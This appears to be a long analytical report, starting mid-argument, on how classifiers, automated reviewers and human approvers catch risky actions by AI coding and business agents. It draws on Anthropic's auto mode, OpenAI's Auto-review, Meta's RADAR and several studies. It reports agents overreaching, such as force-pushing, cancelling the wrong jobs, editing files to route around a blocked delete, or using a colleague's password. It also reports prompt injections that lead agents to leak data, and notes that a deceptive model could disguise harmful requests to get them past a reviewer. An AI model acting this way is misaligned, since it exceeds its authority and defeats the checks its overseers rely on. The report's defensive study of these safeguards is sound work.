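The second stage reviews only the actions the first stage blocks. It can release a blocked action but can't catch one that the first stage missed, so adding it can only raise the miss rate.

Whether the second stage is worth adding depends on the stakes. Suppose developers' agents take 10,000 harmless actions and ten dangerous ones. The second stage reduces false alarms from 850 to 40 but lets through one more dangerous action on average, which is probably worthwhile for routine coding. The invoice agent takes only ten high-stakes actions a day. At the same rate, the first stage alone would raise less than one false alarm a day, so there would be little reason to add the second.

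The 17% is also very uncertain, because it corresponds to nine misses in 52 cases. A standard way to calculate the uncertainty is the Wilson interval:

(p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n)

Here p is the observed rate (9/52), n is the number of cases (52), and z is 1.96 for a 95% interval. The result is 0.196 ± 0.102, or roughly 9% to 30%. Anthropic's sample is too small to show whether the classifier misses one dangerous action in 11 or almost one in three.

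Even this range holds only if the 52 cases are typical of overreach. Somebody noticed all 52, and if the unnoticed cases are subtler, the true miss rate could be higher.

In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier had identified the action as dangerous but accepted weak evidence of consent. For example, it treated a user's request to "clean up the PR" (a proposed code change) as permission to force-push. Anthropic tried rewording the classifier's instructions but found no version whose benefits outweighed its drawbacks.

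Anthropic recommends auto mode to people who would otherwise run the agent without checks, and advises against replacing careful human review with it on high-stakes systems. In a later experiment, however, auto mode's classifier caught far more dangerous commands than 1,053 paid testers did.

### The retest with Apollo Research

Later in 2026 Anthropic had Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, attack auto mode in a two-week pilot. Apollo inserted artificial attacks into records of real coding sessions and gave Anthropic a set of the attacks that succeeded. Anthropic then strengthened the classifier, mainly by giving it more information about the environment it was protecting.

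Apollo tested the new version on further attacks that Anthropic had never seen. The classifier now caught about half of the attacks it had previously missed, but missed about 2% of those it had previously caught. Across all the attacks, including those Apollo had shared, the miss rate fell from 12% to 7%.

That combined figure probably overstates the new version's performance a little, because Anthropic could work directly on the shared attacks. If the old classifier had also missed 12% of the unseen attacks, the new one would miss half of those (6%) plus 2% of the other 88% (1.8%), or nearly 8% in total. That would still be a clear improvement that carried over to new attacks.

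Auto mode's 17% miss rate in March and its later 7% rate aren't directly comparable because they come from different kinds of actions. The 17% comes from real sessions where an agent went too far while trying to help. The 7% comes from Apollo's artificial attacks, which Anthropic notes were more malicious than anything the agent would do unprompted. Malicious actions may be easier to recognise than a helpful agent's overreach, which often resembles the task the user set. Anthropic warns against treating the 7% as the miss rate in real use.

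### Why an independent test found a much higher miss rate

*Measuring the Permission Gate* (Ji, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested auto mode on requests with a clear purpose but often a vague target. Its benchmark, AmPermBench, contains 128 requests to delete old branches, cancel computing jobs, restart services or delete stored files. The system always also contains similar items that the agent isn't allowed to touch. For example, a user might ask the agent to cancel "my stale job for ticket 4812" when another job has almost the same name.

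The agent attempted 253 actions that would change something, and 142 of them went beyond what the user had authorised.

| Actions | Unauthorised actions allowed | Authorised actions blocked |
|---|---|---|
| Reviewed by the classifier | 64 of 91 (70%) | 22 of 69 (32%) |
| Edits inside the project | 51 of 51 (100%) | 0 of 42 (0%) |
| All | 115 of 142 (81%) | 22 of 111 (20%) |

Auto mode didn't block the edits because it never checks them. When the agent couldn't find the usual command for deleting stored files, it often opened the project file that listed them and removed the entries directly. Anthropic exempts such edits because developers can review them later. That works for source code, but if a live system acts on the file immediately, the damage may be done before anyone reviews the change.

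The exemption explains only a small part of the gap between 81% and Anthropic's 17%, since the classifier still missed 70% of the unauthorised actions it reviewed. Most of the gap probably comes from the choice of cases. Ji and colleagues deliberately placed permitted and forbidden targets side by side. A reviewer often has to know who owns a job or which system it runs on to tell them apart. The agent finds that information in tool results, which the classifier doesn't see. Anthropic's cases arose in ordinary work, where overreach is presumably more obvious on average. Ji and colleagues say that the two rates aren't directly comparable.

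Their results also show that auto mode's classifier became more cautious when the stakes were higher, but not much better at telling authorised actions from unauthorised ones. When requests concerned live or shared systems instead of test systems or local copies, its miss rate fell from 88% to 75%, but its false alarm rate rose from 9% to 35%. Ji and colleagues suggest asking the user to confirm such actions instead of blocking them.

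The test is limited because it simulated the command-line tools, ran each request only once, and used another Claude model to judge which actions were authorised. A person who checked 50 of those judgements agreed with 44. Reversing the six disputed ones would lower the overall miss rate only to 79.6%, so errors in the model's judgements are unlikely to explain the result.

How often agents overreach also depends heavily on the situation. Lim and Neo (2026), in *Probing agent overeagerness in realistic settings with continuation audits*, took 100 real coding sessions and had a model continue each one towards a particular temptation. They tested three agents in three situations, and the tempting behaviour occurred in 1% to 94% of sessions, depending on the agent and the situation. Agents used a colleague's password to finish a task in only 1% to 6% of sessions. A company therefore can't assume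 that an overreach rate or a miss rate from someone else's test will hold for its own agent.

### What has changed in auto mode since the spring

The March and April figures are for an older version of the classifier, which ran on Claude Sonnet 4.6. The classifier now runs on Sonnet 5 by default. Anthropic has also changed what counts as dangerous. In March, the classifier was supposed to block an agent from sending changes straight to a project's main branch. Anthropic now allows this by default in the repository where the agent is working, although the classifier still checks for force-pushes and leaked passwords. A new miss rate on the same 52 cases would therefore not be comparable with the old one unless someone first relabelled the cases under the new rules.

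Many more people now rely on the classifier. Auto mode became the default for new Claude Code sessions on most individual and team plans in August 2026. Anthropic says it is the default for interactive sessions on every plan from version 2.1.283, and Soldani was already checking a later version, 2.1.322, on 12 November. Unattended runs still start in manual mode if nobody has chosen a mode, and any call that needs approval then fails unless the operator has arranged for it in advance.

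### OpenAI's Auto-review

OpenAI's Codex sorts actions by whether they stay inside a sandbox. In the usual setup, the agent can read files, edit files in a chosen folder and run local commands, but it has no network access. It must ask for approval to do anything else. Auto-review, which OpenAI released in April 2026, sends those requests to a second agent instead of the user.

*Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen et al., 2026) illustrates the effect with 10,000 actions from OpenAI's own use. The sandbox contained 9,280 of them, which ran without review. The reviewer approved 713 of the other 720 and denied seven. After four of the denials, the agent found a safer way to continue, and after the other three, it stopped to ask the user. Manual approval would have interrupted the user 720 times. The proportions depend on how each company sets up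 the sandbox.

OpenAI's reviewer receives more information than Anthropic's classifier does. According to OpenAI's *Auto-review*, it receives the user's messages, the agent's visible messages, and relevant tool calls with their results, but not the agent's hidden reasoning. It can also run read-only checks, though it rarely does. With this information, it could in principle find out who owns a job before the agent cancels it. But the same information exposes it to persuasion by the agent and to hostile text in the tool results, the two risks that Anthropic tried to avoid.

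After three denials in a row, or ten in the last 50 reviews, Codex stops the agent's current turn. The user can then approve one of the denied actions for a single retry. The reviewer checks the retry too, and can still refuse it if the policy doesn't let users override that kind of denial.

OpenAI tested the reviewer mostly on artificial cases. It caught 90.3% of the overreach (a 9.7% miss rate) and 99.3% of prompt injections that tried to run hostile code, steal secrets or upload data. When the test also included prompt injections that tried to delete or tamper with data, the reviewer caught 90.2%, though OpenAI says most of the additional misses were too minor to block. These rates aren't comparable to Anthropic's 17%, which comes from real cases.

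The reviewer accepted 99.1% of the real requests that users had approved, so it seldom blocks actions that users would allow. The figure is weaker evidence that the reviewer's approvals are right, because users may have approved some of those requests without reading them.

Trębacz and colleagues say that auto-review does not guarantee security and that their own testers found ways to mislead it into approving commands. They note that it does not review what happens inside the sandbox, so it can't stop an agent from ruining files in a folder where the agent has permission to write. They also say it isn't a defence against a model that deliberately hides its intentions, since such a model could make a harmful request look innocent.

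Some actions outside the sandbox also go unreviewed, because users can write rules that allow them. A sizeable minority of users at OpenAI had allowed every command beginning with "python", and such a command can do nearly anything. Claude Code suspends broad rules like this in auto mode, and OpenAI advises users to write narrower ones.

Internally, OpenAI combines the reviewer with a list of websites that Codex may contact, approval for unfamiliar ones, settings that employees cannot override, and logs that the security team uses to investigate alerts (OpenAI, 2026).

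A sandbox would be less useful for sorting the invoice agent's actions, because payments, emails and changes to supplier records all take effect outside it. The company would still have to grade those actions.

### How much of the protection comes from the gate?

Anthropic commissioned Trajectory Labs to compare how well its auto mode and OpenAI's Auto-review resist prompt injection. The testers ran 72 attacks ten times each. No attempts succeeded against three Claude models in auto mode, while 5.83% succeeded against OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol with Auto-review.

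The results without a gate suggest that Anthropic's gate contributed little to this result. When the testers switched off auto mode's checks, only 0.09% of attacks succeeded against the Claude models on average, so the classifier had almost none left to stop. With full access and no review, GPT-5.6 Sol fell for 19.03%, so Auto-review and its sandbox together prevented about 70% of the attacks that would otherwise have succeeded.

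The test did not include the protections in either company's own browser extension. Anthropic also notes that OpenAI released a newer version of Auto-review about a week before the results were published, and that this version could change the results. The 90.3% that OpenAI reported in April also predates that version.

### Running a command before judging it

The text of a command doesn't always show what the command will do. *Shall We Approve?* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of `make clean`, which developers use to delete temporary files. A file in each project determines what the command deletes, so a reviewer that reads only the command can't tell whether it will remove a folder of temporary files or the source code and its entire history.

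The Caper system saves a copy of the agent's closed environment, runs the agent's command in the original without network access, and records which files changed, which passwords the command read and which outside addresses it tried to reach. A model then compares a short report of these effects with what the user asked for. If the model approves, the changes stay. If it doesn't, Caper restores the saved copy and tells the agent why.

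Wu and colleagues compared Caper with six existing systems, including auto mode with a different model as its classifier. On 682 tasks with various dangers, 6.7% of Caper's runs ended in harm, compared with 14.8% to 21.2% for the others. On 102 tasks where the harm was hidden inside a tool that the command started, 7.8% of Caper's runs ended in harm, compared with 35.3% to 94.1% for the others. Caper blocked only 1% of otherwise identical tasks in which the tool was harmless.

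The tasks in the second set are designed to hide what Caper can observe, so they suit Caper particularly well. The first set is a fairer comparison, and Caper still more than halved the harm there.

The method works only for actions that software can undo completely. Caper can reverse a deletion inside its own environment, but it couldn't make a trial payment from a real bank account and take the money back. For actions like that, the reviewer has to decide beforehand.

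### Meta's RADAR for code changes

Meta checks finished code changes before they enter its shared code. Adams, Banga and colleagues (2026) report in *Automating Low-Risk Code Review at Meta* that the number of changes per developer rose 51% in a year, and they attribute more than 80% of the increase to AI agents. The share of changes that people reviewed within 24 hours was falling. Meta's system, RADAR, identifies low-risk changes that can be merged without human review or reviewed by a person afterwards.

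It relies on a risk score from a model that predicts how likely each change is to cause harm, mainly a failure in a live product. The score ranks changes against each other, so a threshold of 20% means that only the safest fifth qualify. The threshold depends on where the change came from. These are typical settings, which each part of the company can adjust:

| Source of the change | Changes that qualify |
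|---|---|
| Fixed program that makes the same kind of edit everywhere | All, once engineers have approved the program |
| AI agent following instructions with a strong safety record | Safest 50% |
| Other AI agents | Safest 20% |
| Person | Safest 5% |

People probably face the strictest threshold because their changes vary much more than those of the AI agents, which carry out narrow, repetitive tasks such as removing unused code.

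Meta stores the agents' instructions in "runbooks", one for each kind of task, and tracks each one's record. RADAR accepts a runbook's changes only if the runbook has caused no production incidents in the past 60 days, developers have reversed or rejected few of its changes, and there are enough changes to judge by. If two runbooks produce identical code but one has a history of reversals, RADAR accepts changes only from the other. A daily cap on each runbook's changes, from 10 up to 2,000 for those with a good record, limits the damage a faulty runbook can do before anyone notices.

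A change that passes the risk score then goes to a language model, which reads the code. The change passes this review only if the model classifies every part of it as safe, with a confidence of at least 8 out of 10. A single warning sign sends the change to a person. If a change by an AI agent passes, it still waits for a set period, during which a person can reject it. Code that falls under US financial reporting law is never eligible. Meta has developed a successor to the original language-model reviewer, and RADAR uses both.

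RADAR has reviewed 535,290 changes and added 331,720 of them to the shared code. Developers reversed the changes it reviewed at one-third the rate of other changes, and those changes caused production incidents at one-fiftieth the rate.

Much of this gap would exist even if RADAR's review did nothing, because RADAR selects changes that were unlikely to cause trouble. Adams and colleagues give an example in which the 10% of changes with the highest risk scores include 60% of those that cause incidents. The other 90% then include the remaining 40%, so the incident rate is 60/10 = 6 times the average in the risky group and 40/90 = 0.44 times the average in the rest. The safer group's rate is therefore less than one-thirteenth of the risky group's before any review. RADAR's thresholds are stricter than that for most sources, and it excludes sensitive code, so selection could account for an even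 larger gap.

Meta's experts examined every incident among the RADAR-reviewed changes and apparently concluded that a human reviewer would not have caught any of them. This more direct evidence on the value of human review is encouraging, but the experts were judging with hindsight and worked for the company that built the system.

Meta also raised one threshold from the safest 25% of changes to the safest 50% and reports that safety did not get worse, but it was changing other parts of the system at the same time. A more convincing test would be to send a random half of the changes RADAR would accept to human reviewers, and compare how many in each half later cause incidents.

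## Do people catch dangerous actions when they are asked to approve them?

Most schemes described so far ask a person to approve an agent's riskiest or most doubtful actions. This adds safety only if people stop dangerous actions that the software would have let through. In an experiment with more than a thousand people, participants rarely stopped such actions.

### Anthropic's experiment with 1,053 testers

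Anthropic published the experiment in August 2026. It hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor for a coding study. The testers worked in a test environment, not on their own projects. They knew they were being evaluated, but not what the study measured. Partway through each session, one permission prompt showed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. Only the text of the prompt changed, so approving it never ran anything dangerous.

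The testers blocked the dangerous command in 143 of the 1,053 sessions, or 13.6%. Auto mode's classifier blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89%.

| | Classifier blocked | Classifier allowed |
|---|---|---|
| Tester blocked | 137 | 6 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 |

The right-hand column shows how much a person would add as a backup to an automated reviewer. The testers caught only six of the 116 commands that the classifier let through, so using both checks would have stopped 943 commands instead of 937.

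Detection also got worse as sessions went on. Testers blocked about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session but only about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while the classifier's rate stayed flat. Approval fatigue would produce this pattern, but part of the decline could also arise because people who click quickly without reading may get through more prompts. Fatigue can't explain why testers blocked so few dangerous commands early in a session.

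Chance is a minor concern with so many sessions, since the 95% interval for the testers' detection rate runs from about 12% to 16%. The artificial setting is a bigger concern. The testers had no code, data or job at risk, so they may have approved commands they would have questioned at work. But knowing that someone was evaluating them may have made them more careful. Anthropic was also testing its own product, and it published the result in the announcement that auto mode would become the default.

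The experiment measured only misses, not false alarms, so the classifier's 89% catch rate is impressive only because its false alarm rate in ordinary use is low (0.4% in the March figures). The commands in the experiment were also clearly dangerous. The classifier did much worse on the ambiguous requests that Ji and colleagues wrote, and Anthropic's experiment can't show how people would have done on those.

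The 13.6% figure would probably be different in other workplaces. But the gap between people and the classifier is so wide that a more realistic setting is unlikely to close it for commands of this kind.

### How people handle requests in everyday use

Claude Code's users approve 97% of permission prompts, according to Anthropic. That proves little by itself, because most commands are harmless. If one command in a hundred were dangerous, a perfect reviewer would approve 99%. Users reject 39% of the agent's proposed plans, which is more informative because they are evidently willing to say no when they have something they can judge. However, they may reject a plan simply because they want the work done differently, so the 39% measures engagement rather than how well they spot danger.

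Many users choose to see fewer approval prompts. By June 2026, about half of active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written a rule that lets some shell commands run without approval. A quarter of interactive sessions started with permission prompts switched off.

In *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) surveyed software practitioners, 107 of whom answered the questions on permissions. Of these, 47.7% said they read requests carefully, and about a fifth said they approve by default. A third said they had become less careful over time, which Salerno and colleagues consider an underestimate because the answers were self-reported. One interviewee said, "There's no way that I can actually go through all the permission requests."

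Most respondents (76.6%) said they look more closely at requests to write, delete or gain extra privileges. In effect, they sort actions into risk tiers themselves. This works only if the prompt makes clear that the action is risky, and prompts often don't.

Zhong, Liao and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files*, collected 290 public reports of coding agents misusing their access to files. Of these, 158 describe confirmed harm, and the others demonstrate an attack or point out a flaw. Missing or inadequate user review was among the causes in 105 reports. In 80 of them the user had allowed actions to run without asking, and in 31 the prompt didn't make clear what the command would do (a few reports involve both). Commands such as `python3 setup.py` and `make clean` don't reveal what they will do when run. People chose to publish these reports, so the numbers don't measure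 how often approval fails in general.

As users gain experience, they approve fewer actions individually and interrupt more often. According to data Anthropic released in February 2026, summarised in Resilient Cyber's *The Human in the Loop Illusion*, new users let the agent run with full auto-approval in roughly 20% of sessions, while users with 750 sessions do so in over 40%. Over the same span, the share of turns in which users interrupt the agent rises from about 5% to 9%. Anthropic's own text, reposted in The Greek Courier's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), attributes this to users moving from approving each step in advance to watching and stepping in. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* concludes, however, that experienced users don't intervene much more often.

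Whichever reading is right, watching an agent and interrupting it suits work that people can undo. A developer who stops a coding agent halfway through a bad edit can restore the file, but by the time someone stops the invoice agent, the payment may have left the bank.

### What the flagged sessions can show

Anthropic also measured harm in real sessions from May and June 2026. It used only sessions that its safety pipeline had flagged for review, from accounts that had agreed to this use of their data. A model graded the severity of any harm in each session from 0 to 10, and separately graded how explicitly the user had asked for the harmful action. A severity of 7 meant damage such as deleting rows from a live database. Harm rated 7 or higher that the user had not explicitly requested occurred in 6.3% of the manually approved sessions and 2.4% of the auto-mode sessions.

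Both percentages describe flagged sessions, so neither is the chance that an ordinary session ends in serious harm. Leaving aside harm that the pipeline never noticed, that chance is:

serious harm per session = (share of sessions flagged) × (share of flagged sessions with serious harm)

Suppose the pipeline flags 10 of every 10,000 manual sessions and 30 of every 10,000 auto-mode sessions. Serious harm would then occur in 0.63 manual sessions and 0.72 auto-mode sessions per 10,000 of each, making manual approval slightly safer. Manual approval is safer whenever the pipeline flags auto-mode sessions more than about 2.6 times as often as manual ones, but Anthropic did not publish the flagging rates.

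The two groups of users may also differ. If users follow Anthropic's advice to review high-stakes changes themselves, manual sessions will contain more opportunities for serious harm, even if both kinds of check work equally well. The data establish that serious harm gets past manual approval in real use. The data also fit the experiment's result, but they can't show that auto mode caused the lower figure.

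### People who caught more than half

Human reviewers did much better in an experiment by Yan. The 113 participants were US adults who did not work in the software industry. Each supervised a simulated assistant through a scripted day of 18 actions, involving errands such as email and a trip to the airport. The day's tasks required 11 of the actions. The other seven were overreach, such as buying a $25 lounge pass, reading private messages or permanently deleting an old timesheet.

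Some participants decided whether to approve each action. Others saw only the ten actions that a model had escalated, including all seven cases of overreach. The rest first set a standing rule of "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four kinds of action (spending, sending or publishing, deleting, and reading private data).

| Participants | Number | Requests per person | Overreach blocked |
|---|---|---|---|
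| Asked about every action | 34 | 18 | 59.6% |
| Asked after a model had filtered | 44 | 10 | 53.9% |
| Wrote standing rules first | 35 | 10.9 | 39.6% |

After adjustment, the rule-writers blocked about 20 percentage points less overreach than the people who had to decide every time (95% interval: 8 to 32 points). They also blocked less than the filtered group, but that difference was less certain and was not statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons.

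Participants set 114 of the 140 rules to "ask", so most overreach still came back to them as a request. Being asked can't by itself explain the weaker protection, since people who were asked about every action blocked more overreach. The rule-writers approved 66.8% of the overreach they were asked about (133 of 199 requests), compared with 40.3% among those asked every time. If they had also approved 40.3%, they would have blocked about 61% of all overreach, and the gap would have disappeared.

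Yan's design can't identify the cause. Strict people may have written "never" rules, which left more lenient people to answer the requests. But those rules blocked only 31 of the 245 cases, and even if the people who wrote them would have refused all 31, removing those cases would raise a 40.3% approval rate to only about 46%. Perhaps writing rules made people feel that they had already dealt with the risk, although they did not report a greater sense of control than the other participants.

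Some of the approvals in this experiment were reasonable. Of the 34 people asked about every action, 30 let the assistant phone the airport to confirm the flight, which the task did not call for but many travellers would welcome. Excluding that action, their approval rate for overreach falls from 40% to 32%. But when the participants who wrote rules were asked about 56 actions they had earlier said the assistant should never take, they approved 24.

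### Why the results differ so much

In Yan's study, people who were asked about every action blocked 60% of the overreach, while Anthropic's testers blocked 14% of the dangerous commands. A third experiment, in *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026), helps narrow down the reasons for this difference. In it, 80 volunteers each judged 12 requests, half of them unsafe. The 20 who saw an ordinary prompt with a short description blocked 45% of the unsafe requests.

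Session length explains only part of the gap. Yan's participants spent an average of 142 seconds on 18 decisions, too short a time for much fatigue. But Anthropic's testers blocked only about 17% even early in their sessions, so fatigue can explain the fall from 17% to 5% but not the difference between 60% and 17%.

Expertise doesn't seem to help, since the professional testers did far worse than the lay participants. It may even hurt, because familiarity was the main reason people took less care in Salerno and colleagues' study.

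The wording of the requests probably matters more. Yan's participants read a plain sentence that named the data, recipient or amount, while Anthropic's testers had to work out what a command would do. But Hossain and colleagues' volunteers also had little information and still blocked 45%.

Anthropic's experiment differed from both other studies in two more ways. Its testers were trying to get coding work done, and each prompt interrupted them, whereas participants in the other studies only had to judge requests. Dangerous requests were also rarer, with one in a session that could run past 50 prompts, compared with 7 of 18 requests in Yan's study and 6 of 12 in the study by Hossain and colleagues.

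People miss a larger share of targets in visual searches when the targets are rare. Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005), in *Rare items often missed in visual searches*, asked people to look for a tool among other objects on a screen. Participants missed 7% of the tools when half of the images contained one, and 30% when only 1% did. Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013) found a similar effect among radiologists, in *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*. They added test mammograms to the normal workload of a breast-screening clinic, where cancer is rare, and radiologists missed 30% of the cancers. When radiologists read the same images in a laboratory set where half showed cancer, they missed 12%.

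Wolfe, Horowitz and colleagues (2007) concluded in a follow-up, *Low target prevalence is a stubborn source of errors in visual search tasks*, that people remain just as able to tell targets from other objects. They demand stronger evidence before they say that a target is there. To some extent this is reasonable. A reviewer who wants to keep total costs down should stop an action when

(how many times likelier the evidence is if the action is bad) > ((1 − p) / p) × (cost of a needless stop / cost of a miss)

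where p is the share of requests that are bad. If both errors cost the same, the evidence has to be 99 times likelier under "bad" when one request in a hundred is bad, but only just over once when half are. The costs are rarely equal, though. Take the earlier figures for a change to a supplier's bank details (one request in 200 forged, a €1 check, a €48,000 loss). The threshold is then 199 × 1/48,000, or about 0.004, so the reviewer should check even when the evidence strongly suggests that the request is genuine. The danger is that reviewers adjust to how rarely they see a forgery and not to what one would cost.

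Some of these misses happen because people press the wrong key. Fleck and Mitroff (2007), in *Rare targets are rarely missed in correctable search*, found that people often noticed the target just after doing so, and that letting them correct their last answer removed many of the errors. Van Wert, Horowitz and Wolfe (2009) found that allowing corrections did not solve the problem in harder searches that resembled baggage screening.

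Rarity alone is unlikely to explain Anthropic's result, since the searchers in Wolfe's study still found 70% of the rarest targets. Distraction and hard-to-read commands probably contributed too. Hossain and colleagues call for studies that vary how rare unsafe requests are, which would show how much each factor matters.

### Fewer and clearer requests

Sending people fewer requests should reduce fatigue and make bad actions a larger share of the requests they see. Suppose one of the invoice agent's 1,000 daily actions is bad, and it is among the ten high-stakes ones. Showing a reviewer only the high-stakes actions, instead of all of them, raises the share that are bad from one in 1,000 to one in ten.

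An automated reviewer before the human reviewer undoes much of this benefit. If it catches 89% of bad actions and lets the harmless ones through, only about 1% of what reaches the person is bad, and those actions are likely to be subtle. The company is still better off with the filter, but it shouldn't count on the person to catch much of what remains.

There is little evidence from AI agents on whether people catch more dangerous actions when they get fewer approval requests. In Yan's study, the group whose requests were filtered saw 10 instead of 18 and blocked no more overreach than the other group, but neither number is large enough to tire anyone.

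Giving reviewers better information has a clearer effect. Hossain and colleagues tested four approval screens, each on 20 volunteers. In one scenario, a user asks an agent to reconcile supplier invoices and send an auditor only the summary totals. Hidden instructions in a supplier's note lead the agent to copy the raw invoice rows into a file named `report.csv` and ask for approval to send it. The recipient is approved and the file name is ordinary, so a reviewer can't see the problem without knowing how the agent made the file.

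| What the reviewer saw | Unsafe requests approved | Safe requests approved | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short description | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 s |
| Exact details of the call | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 s |
| The same, with the user's instructions and a log of earlier steps | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 s |
| The same facts, organised around the consequence | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 s |

Most of the improvement came from giving people the facts. Turning those facts into a statement such as "the attachment was built from raw invoice rows" may have helped further, but the 95% interval for the adjusted difference of 7.9 points includes zero. When a violation depended on a chain of several steps, people approved 7 of 30 unsafe requests both with and without the statement.

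The clearest screen took twice as long to judge as the short description. At that pace, judging ten high-stakes requests a day would take under six minutes, but judging all 1,000 actions would take more than nine hours.

A screen like this also depends on software to work out the consequence correctly. In a separate test, Hossain and colleagues' monitor detected 107 of 120 violations. They have not yet tested whether people notice when the stated consequence is wrong, and a confident but false statement could make reviewers less careful.

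Zhong and colleagues have the user decide after the agent has done the work. Their system, YoloFS, holds an agent's file changes in a temporary layer, and the user reviews the list of changed files before making them permanent. It still asks for permission before the agent reads sensitive files, because nobody can undo a leak. In 11 tasks with hidden harmful side effects, agents noticed and reversed the damage in eight. In the other three, the changes looked like part of the task, and the system held them for the user to accept or reject. On 112 routine tasks, YoloFS needed fewer user interactions and matched the usual success rate. These results show that the user still had a chance to reject the damage, but they don't show whether a busy person would have spotted it.

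Asking people to approve a plan instead of each step looks promising because they engage with plans, but Anthropic's 39% rejection rate for plans does not measure whether they catch dangerous ones. A plan can leave out the detail that matters. For example, "Update supplier records and pay this week's invoices" is a sensible plan even if one of the new account numbers comes from a forged letter. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) cites research in which experienced developers treated an agent's plan as a reliable guide to what it would then do. Software would therefore have to hold any action that departs from the approved plan.

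### Testing and protecting the reviewers

A company can test its reviewers by planting requests that it knows to be bad. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a report for the Australian government, recommends doing this with invented failures or replays of past near misses. Mitchell and colleagues suggest that reviewers who miss a test should take a break, change tasks or be retrained.

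Anthropic's experiment was a test of this kind, so the method works for measuring reviewers of agents, but it has not been shown to improve them. Visual-search research gives some reason to hope that it could. Wolfe and colleagues found in 2007 that short bursts of practice with many targets and immediate feedback helped people stay alert when targets became rare again.

A small team needs a long time to measure its detection rate precisely. If the invoice company plants one false request each working day and its reviewers catch 48 of the first 60, their detection rate is 80%, but after about three months the 95% confidence interval is still 68% to 88%. The company also has to make sure that approving a planted payment doesn't send any money.

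Reid and colleagues also propose a maximum load for each reviewer, set separately for each tier and period. The company would track how long requests wait, how quickly people approve them, how often they refuse and how many planted errors they catch. When the load exceeds the limit, the company would slow the agents down, pause the less important ones or add reviewers. Reid and colleagues give no number for the limit, and Anthropic's data don't provide one either, because the testers were already missing most dangerous commands well before the fiftieth prompt.

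Mitchell and colleagues add enforced breaks, rotation between tasks and a rule that the person who approves an action should not benefit from it. Claude Code's ordinary prompts break that rule by design, since the developer who wants the task finished also approves each step. In the invoice company, a clerk under pressure to pay suppliers on time should not approve changes to the suppliers' bank details.

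Both works recommend these load limits, breaks and separate roles without testing them on people who supervise agents. Mitchell and colleagues also warn that tracking reviewers is a form of workplace surveillance and that people may start working to score well on whatever is measured. For example, if the company judged its staff on how many planted requests they caught, staff might learn to recognise the planted requests instead of the forgeries.

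## How much review should each tier get?

Reviewers cost money and catch only some of the harmful actions they see. A company can decide whether to review a tier by comparing the cost of a review with the loss it prevents on average.

### The basic rule

Let p be the chance that an action is harmful, L the loss if it goes ahead, q the chance that a review catches it, and c the cost of the review. Without a review, the company expects to lose p × L. With one, it pays c and expects to lose p × (1 − q) × L, because the reviewer misses some harmful actions. Review therefore pays if

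p × q × L > c

The cost c includes both the €1 for the reviewer's two minutes and the cost of stopping harmless actions. If the reviewer stops 5% of harmless actions, and each stop costs €20 in delays and phone calls, that adds about €1, so c is about €2.

Suppose the invoice company's reviewers catch 80% of harmful actions (q = 0.8). The values of p and L below are also assumptions.

| Tier | Actions a day | p | L | Loss prevented per review | Human review at €2 | Automated check at €0.01 |
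|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low: reading and looking up | 900 | 0.0001 | €50 | €0.004 | No | No |
| Middle: routine changes and payments | 90 | 0.001 | €2,000 | €1.60 | No | Yes |
| Top: large payments, new bank details | 10 | 0.002 | €50,000 | €80 | Yes | Yes |

Human review of the top tier costs €20 a day and prevents an average loss of €800. Reviewing the low tier would cost €1,800 a day to prevent €3.60. Reviewing the middle tier comes close to breaking even, at €180 a day to prevent €144. But the €144 is based on payments of €2,000, the largest in that tier, so the true benefit is smaller.

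The automated check seems well worth its cost in the middle tier, but only if it raises few false alarms. In Anthropic's March figures, auto mode stopped 0.4% of harmless actions. At that rate, if it costs €2 for a person to sort out each false alarm, they add less than a cent per action. In Ji and colleagues' harder test, the same classifier missed 70% of unauthorised actions and blocked 32% of authorised ones. At those rates, the check would prevent €0.60 in losses per action and cost €0.65, almost all of it from false alarms.

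Running both checks on the top tier makes q harder to estimate. If the automated check catches 80% of harmful actions, p falls to about 0.0004 among the actions it allows. A person who caught 80% of the remaining harmful actions would still prevent €16 of expected harm per review. But people and software often miss the same actions. Anthropic's testers stopped only about 5% of the dangerous commands that the classifier had allowed. At that rate, the human review would prevent only about €1, less than it costs. The planted test requests should therefore include some that the software lets through.

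The rule recommends reviewing all of a tier's actions or none, because they all have the same p and L. The quality engineer Emmanuel Papadakis describes a similar criterion for manufacturers, derived by the statistician W. E. Deming, under which they inspect either every incoming part or none.

Reviewing only part of a tier can make sense if unreviewed errors cause further errors. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) models this by multiplying the harm per unreviewed action by (1 + βa), where a is the share of actions that nobody reviews and β is how strongly errors spread. In its example, the harm per unreviewed action before this multiplier is a third of the cost of a review. If errors didn't spread, it would be best to review nothing, but with a β of about 1.3, it is best to review roughly a fifth of the actions. The invoice agent's errors spread because a misread account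 number can end up in a supplier's record and in every later payment. The agent's middle tier is so close to breaking even that weak spreading would justify some human review.

### Uncertain probabilities and ruinous losses

A company rarely knows p, but it can work out how wrong its guess would have to be to change the decision. Human review breaks even when p = c/(q × L). The break-even rate for the top tier is one action in 20,000, a fortieth of the assumed rate. For the low tier it is one in 20, or 500 times the assumed rate, so even a bad guess would leave both decisions unchanged. The middle tier breaks even at one in 800, so the decision would change if the true rate were more than 25% above the assumed one in 1,000.

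If several values of p are possible, the company should use their average, weighted by how likely each one is. Suppose it is 90% sure that one middle-tier action in 1,000 is harmful, but thinks there is a 10% chance that a new kind of fraud has raised the rate to one in 50. The weighted average is 0.0029, so human review of a middle-tier action prevents €4.64 in losses on average, which is now more than the review costs.

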